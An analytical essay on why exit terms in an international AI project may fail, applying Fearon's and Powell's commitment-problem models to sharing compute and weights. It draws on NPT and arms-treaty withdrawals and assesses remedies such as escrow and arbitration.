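A promise to hand over advanced AI is harder to believe than a promise to pay an ordinary debt, because the handover changes who will get their way in the next dispute. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer a deal to a break, but one will later have good reason to go back on it, and the other knows that.

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states dividing territory. In each round one of them demands a new border, and the other accepts it or goes to war. The more territory a state holds, the better its chance of winning. As long as each small transfer shifts the odds only slightly, a state that is losing territory never fights early, before it gets weaker, because the other state asks for no more than it will give up without a fight. Where extra territory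 adds a lot to military strength, the weaker state can, a little at a time, lose everything this way.

If computing power works like that kind of territory, because AI speeds up the building of better AI, gradual losses may be a greater risk to a small member than an open refusal to pay. The host could cut the member's access and lower the valuation of its share slightly each year, without ever taking enough at once to make leaving worthwhile.

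Peace can fail when a small transfer suddenly shifts the odds of winning a war, as when a strip of land includes a mountain pass. Handing over a copy of a model's weights can have the same effect, because half the file is nearly useless but the whole file is a working model. States can transfer chips more gradually, a few hundred at a time.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) works out how large and fast a shift in power has to be to break a deal. Its condition fits the example of states A and B. Suppose the project produces benefits worth 5 every year, and both states value next year's benefits at 95% of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 100 today. By breaking away now, A could secure 45 and B could secure 25, as when B had a right to chips. A breakthrough is a year away, after which A could secure 85 alone.

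To keep B from leaving today, A can give it all of this year's benefits, which are 5. A can also promise B a share of the later benefits, but B will not believe any promise that leaves A with less than the 85 it could then take for itself. B can therefore count on at most the remaining 15, worth 14.25 today. Staying gives B at most 19.25 in total, so it does better by leaving at once with its 25. The project breaks up even though the two states would produce 30 more together than apart.

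In Powell's terms, the deal fails because the shift in A's favour (0.95 × 85 − 45 = 35.75) is larger than the 30 that A and B gain by cooperating. If the breakthrough raised A only to 75, B could count on 28.75 and would stay. A large rise spread over many years need not break the deal either.

A has its own reason to cheat. If B left with a working share before the breakthrough, it would hurt A and might become a rival. After the breakthrough, B can do little to punish A for refusing to pay. B therefore has more reason to hurry as the breakthrough gets closer, while A has more reason to stall.

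These models describe wars between leaders who know exactly how strong each side is and will be. Members of an AI project would be guessing how near a breakthrough was, and a break-up might do them so much damage that they would put up with a good deal of mistrust. Powell shows that such damage matters. In Fearon's version, any sudden jump in a side's chance of winning, however small, can cause a war, but only because the losses from fighting become negligible next to the future benefits. If a break destroys a fraction *d* of everything at stake, the jump must be at least *d*/(1 − *d*) to cause one, which is 25 percentage points when a fifth is destroyed.

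A state that is about to grow stronger could also bargain over that growth by giving its partners some control over the machines before the breakthrough. Most of the remedies for broken exit terms use this idea.

The shift could be much larger than in the example. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, take seriously the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a world government in practice. Anything it gave to others would be "the project's choice". They favour a coalition partly because it is harder for several leaders to turn autocratic together. In a very simplified model, they put the chance that a democratic leader has authoritarian impulses at 20%. If four leaders had to agree, the chance would fall to 0.2^4, or 0.16%. But a host that can leave with the machines does not need the other three to agree, so the chance returns to 20%.

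### Notice, handover and departure

An orderly exit has three steps, and each side can hold something back at every one of them.

| Step | What the leaver can withhold | What the remaining members can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Money it has not yet paid, its engineers, its piece of the key, supplies it controls | New research, use of the models, entry to the data centres |
| Handover | Access for inspectors, project property on its soil | Weights, chips or cash, approval of the leaver's secure site, export licences |
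| Departure | Respect for its promises not to publish, pass on or retrain the model | Later payments, new versions, replacement chips, trade |

A state that gives notice before taking its share runs a risk, because it alerts the others and then has to wait for them to hand the share over. It could instead secretly copy the files first, and already have its share when it gives notice. Powell finds that an advantage from moving first can break a deal in the same way as a shift in power, and at the same threshold of *d*/(1 − *d*). Cutting off a leaver's access on the day it gives notice would protect the project's research, but would also increase the reward for copying early.

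One side has to act first at the handover, and the other may then not keep its part of the deal. If the project delivers the weights first, the leaver can then turn the inspectors away. If the leaver first admits the inspectors and gives up its piece of the key, the project can still refuse to deliver. The weights have to be handed over all at once, but chips or money can be traded in small steps, for example 1,000 chips after each month of satisfactory inspections, so that neither side risks much at any one time. The last batch should be small, because after it the leaver has nothing more to wait for.

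The three members would fare very differently. The United States would have its share before the first step, and the Netherlands would have something to withhold throughout, but New Zealand would lose most of its leverage once it had paid its contribution for the year.

### What happened when North Korea left

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the closest precedent for a state that joins an agreement, gets access to dangerous technology and then leaves. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to build any and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they can obtain civil nuclear technology.

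Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an older version of the "extraordinary events" clause in the MIRI and Miotti drafts. A member that leaves must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state which extraordinary events led to its decision. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty required neither the statement nor the notice to the Council. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) quote Mohamed Shaker, a historian of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, who thought these additions discouraged hasty withdrawal without weakening the basic right to leave. Article X has no rule on what happens to reactors, fuel or knowledge that the state acquired as a member.

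North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, after the IAEA asked to inspect two sites where it suspected hidden nuclear waste. The Security Council called on North Korea to reconsider. According to the Acronym Institute, the Council could also have ordered the removal of weapons-related equipment, or required North Korea to stay in the treaty until the dispute was over, but it did neither. North Korea suspended its notice on the 89th day of the notice period, after the United States offered to talk. The notice period had given the treaty's other members time to bargain, and the talks led to a 1994 deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

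The deal collapsed in late 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, saying that it had already served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier. The Security Council took no action. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal* criticised the Council for continuing to ignore the withdrawal while North Korea openly declared that it would make nuclear weapons.

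The UN Security Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. Five days after the test, it passed Resolution 1718, which was legally binding. The resolution ordered North Korea to abandon its nuclear programme, to act as if the NPT and its inspection agreement still applied, and to retract its withdrawal from the treaty. *Right to Withdraw from the NPT*, an article written before the treaty's 2005 review conference, had argued that the UN Charter gives the Council the power to do this when a withdrawal threatens peace. The resolution showed that the Council could legally bind a state to terms the state had renounced, but North Korea didn't comply. The Council repeated its demand in Resolution 1874, after a second test in 2009, and North Korea has since carried out four more tests.

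### Proposals to make a leaver give things back

North Korea's departure prompted many proposals for tougher exit terms. Under proposals published by the Carnegie Endowment (2005), a state that withdrew would lose its right to what it had acquired as a member. Suppliers would include in each customer's contract a right to take their equipment back, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, could add that right to its guidelines. The Security Council could also order the state to return the equipment.

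The Council addressed part of this in Resolution 1887, whose text is in the United Nations' *Historic Summit of Security Council Pledges Support for Progress on Stalled Efforts* (2009). The resolution "encourages" suppliers to insist on a right to take back nuclear material and equipment, along with any plutonium or enriched uranium the customer made with them. It "urges" suppliers to require that inspections of what they supplied continue even if the customer ends its agreement with the IAEA. Suppliers are not obliged to do either. The resolution also affirms that a state that leaves is still responsible for breaches it committed as a member.

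Later proposals were no more binding. A working paper for the NPT's 2015 review conference, on the website of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2015), would have required a departing state to return or dismantle imported items if the supplier asked. The conference ended without an agreed document. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of states without nuclear weapons, said it wanted only to stop a departing state from ignoring the safeguards on what it already had, not to change the right to withdraw.

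Pierre Goldschmidt ran the IAEA's inspections when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Goldschmidt (2020), in *Dealing Preventively with NPT Withdrawal*, accepts that nobody can deny states the right to withdraw, and argues for deterring them in advance. As Ford summarises the plan, the Security Council would pass a binding resolution that named no country and gave the IAEA wider powers over any state in breach of its obligations. Council members would have to agree to it before they knew whether it would be used against an ally. The Council has not adopted such a resolution.

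Christopher Ford, who ran American diplomacy on the NPT in 2008, had proposed similar measures. In New Paradigms Forum's *What Like-Minded States Can do to Deter Withdrawal from the NPT*, he writes that governments have acted on none of these ideas, except through Resolution 1887. This slightly understates what governments have done. Since 1978, American law has required new civil nuclear agreements to give the United States a right of return if the partner tests a bomb or ends its inspection agreement, and those clauses bind the countries that sign them.

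No supplier seems to have used such a clause against a state that left the NPT. North Korea is the only state that has left, and it still has a research reactor that the Soviet Union supplied in the 1960s. Taking it back would have achieved little, because North Korea's plutonium came from a reactor it had built itself. Continued inspection has a better record. The IAEA inspects particular plants in India and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, under agreements that don't depend on membership.

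Iran may be the next test of whether a state leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) would honour its exit terms. Its parliament received a fast-tracked withdrawal bill during the American and Israeli strikes of early 2026, according to Business Today's *Iran moves to fast track exit from Nuclear Non Proliferation Treaty*. In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the Security Council, and lawmakers submitted another bill. One of them said that staying in the treaty "brings us nothing but losses" (Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*, from a Hezbollah outlet). In mid-November a senior member of parliament was still calling for withdrawal, according to Iranian state television (Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran*, 2026). The threat may be a bargaining move, but a state that thinks it has already lost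 the benefits of membership has little reason to fear losing them by leaving.

An AI project could copy the American approach by putting a right of return into the contract for each shipment of chips. It could also copy the Indian and Pakistani approach by signing a separate inspection agreement with each member that holds weights. It would have to do both before handing over any chips or weights. A right of return would be of little use for weights, because the departing state could have copied them.

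### Two American departures

The United States has left two major arms treaties by following their withdrawal rules. One was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice in December 2001. Finke quotes him as saying that the treaty prevented America from protecting itself against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles. Russia called the decision a mistake. When the treaty lapsed in June 2002, Russia dropped a separate agreement to cut warheads, and the United States began building an interceptor base in Alaska two days later.

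The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in February 2019 gave six months' notice that it would withdraw. The treaty ended on 2 August. On 18 August the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned.

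These cases are some evidence that a great power will respect a notice period when waiting does little harm to its interests. In both, the United States was ready to use its new freedom almost as soon as the notice period ended. They are weak evidence about whether a great power would hand anything over, because each country owned its own missiles and owed the other nothing. An exit clause in an AI treaty might even help the United States by letting it present its departure as lawful when its partners would otherwise call it a seizure.

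### Remedies to arrange in advance

Members that doubt one another's promises can give up control of some of what they owe before anyone wants to leave. The simplest way is escrow, in which a neutral party holds money and releases it when the conditions are met. In the example of A and B, B left because A could credibly offer it only 19.25, while B could get 25 by leaving. If A irrevocably set aside another 6 for B from its own funds, B would stay.

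Hostile states have used escrow successfully. In January 1981 the United States and Iran settled the hostage crisis with Algeria as mediator. The United States moved nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an Algerian account at the Bank of England, and Algeria released money from it only after the hostages had left Iran. Iran also put $1 billion into a separate account to pay American claims upheld by a new tribunal in The Hague. Iran later let the balance fall below the agreed minimum, but by then American companies and citizens had collected large sums.

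Escrow would protect New Zealand well against a refusal to pay, provided that the bank was somewhere the United States and its allies could not easily reach. A government can lose access to money held abroad if relations with the host country break down, as Russia did when the European Union froze about €200 billion of its central bank reserves in 2022. Escrow would do little to stop the United States from leaving with the machines. The members could require a deposit that it would forfeit if it did, but near a breakthrough it probably would not agree to one big enough to deter it. A deposit would be more likely to deter the Netherlands, which could not run a frontier project with what it kept.

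The project could also put the model weights in escrow. Software buyers often have a third party hold the source code in case the supplier fails. The project could similarly store a locked copy of the weights in a neutral country and give the key to a different custodian. That would help a small funder if the host refused to hand over the weights, but it would create another site to guard, and someone would have to replace the copy with each new model.

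Spreading the project's assets over several countries mainly protects the other members against the host. For example, New Zealand's share of the chips could be kept in Canada or Australia. If the United States then walked out, the others would still have a working cluster, provided they also had a usable copy of the weights. But each new host gains some leverage over the other members, and a small funder would still depend on one of the hosts. The equivalent precaution against the Netherlands is for the project to stockpile spare parts and machines.

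Giving members their share while they still belong is the surest way to protect a small funder, as the cut-off of June 2026 suggested. The other members would then bear the risk, because they would have to trust the funder to keep its promises after it left. They could limit that risk by handing over each member's share gradually, which also fits Fearon's finding that small transfers are less likely to cause a break than sudden ones. Early handover would not restrain the United States, but the other members would lose less if it left.

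Outside arbitration works best on states that need a good reputation or have property within reach of foreign courts. The Netherlands and New Zealand would probably obey an award against them, but the United States might not. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had unlawfully supported armed rebels in Nicaragua and mined the country's harbours, and owed compensation. The United States rejected the Court's jurisdiction and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Nicaragua dropped the case in 1991 without receiving the compensation. The Eurodif dispute, by contrast, ended in a settlement, and in that case a court had money it could freeze. Arbitration would therefore be much more useful to a small funder if the treaty combined it with escrow, so that the arbitrators only had to tell a bank whom to pay.

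The members could also replace exit with a fixed date for renegotiating the whole arrangement. MacAskill and Hadshar favour an explicitly temporary agreement, because people will understand the problem better later and will have advanced AI to help them. Finke notes that a fixed date is easy to verify and has good precedents. However, Finke also notes that developers can spend the last months preparing for the limits to end, and that interested parties know when to lobby.

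For the weaker members, the date of the renegotiation matters more than any of this. MacAskill's draft allows it to happen as late as five years after AGI. By then the shift in power may be over, and New Zealand would be renegotiating with a host that no longer needed it. The Netherlands might have lost its leverage too, if AI had helped others to build machines like ASML's. Intelsat's members did much better when their renegotiation cut the American vote to 40%, but the United States had not gained a decisive lead over them in the meantime. An AI project could instead renegotiate before each large training run, when partners could still threaten to withhold money and chips that the host needs. That would give the Netherlands regular chances to use its leverage. New Zealand would gain much less unless it bargained as part of a coalition, and the United States could still refuse any terms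 it disliked.
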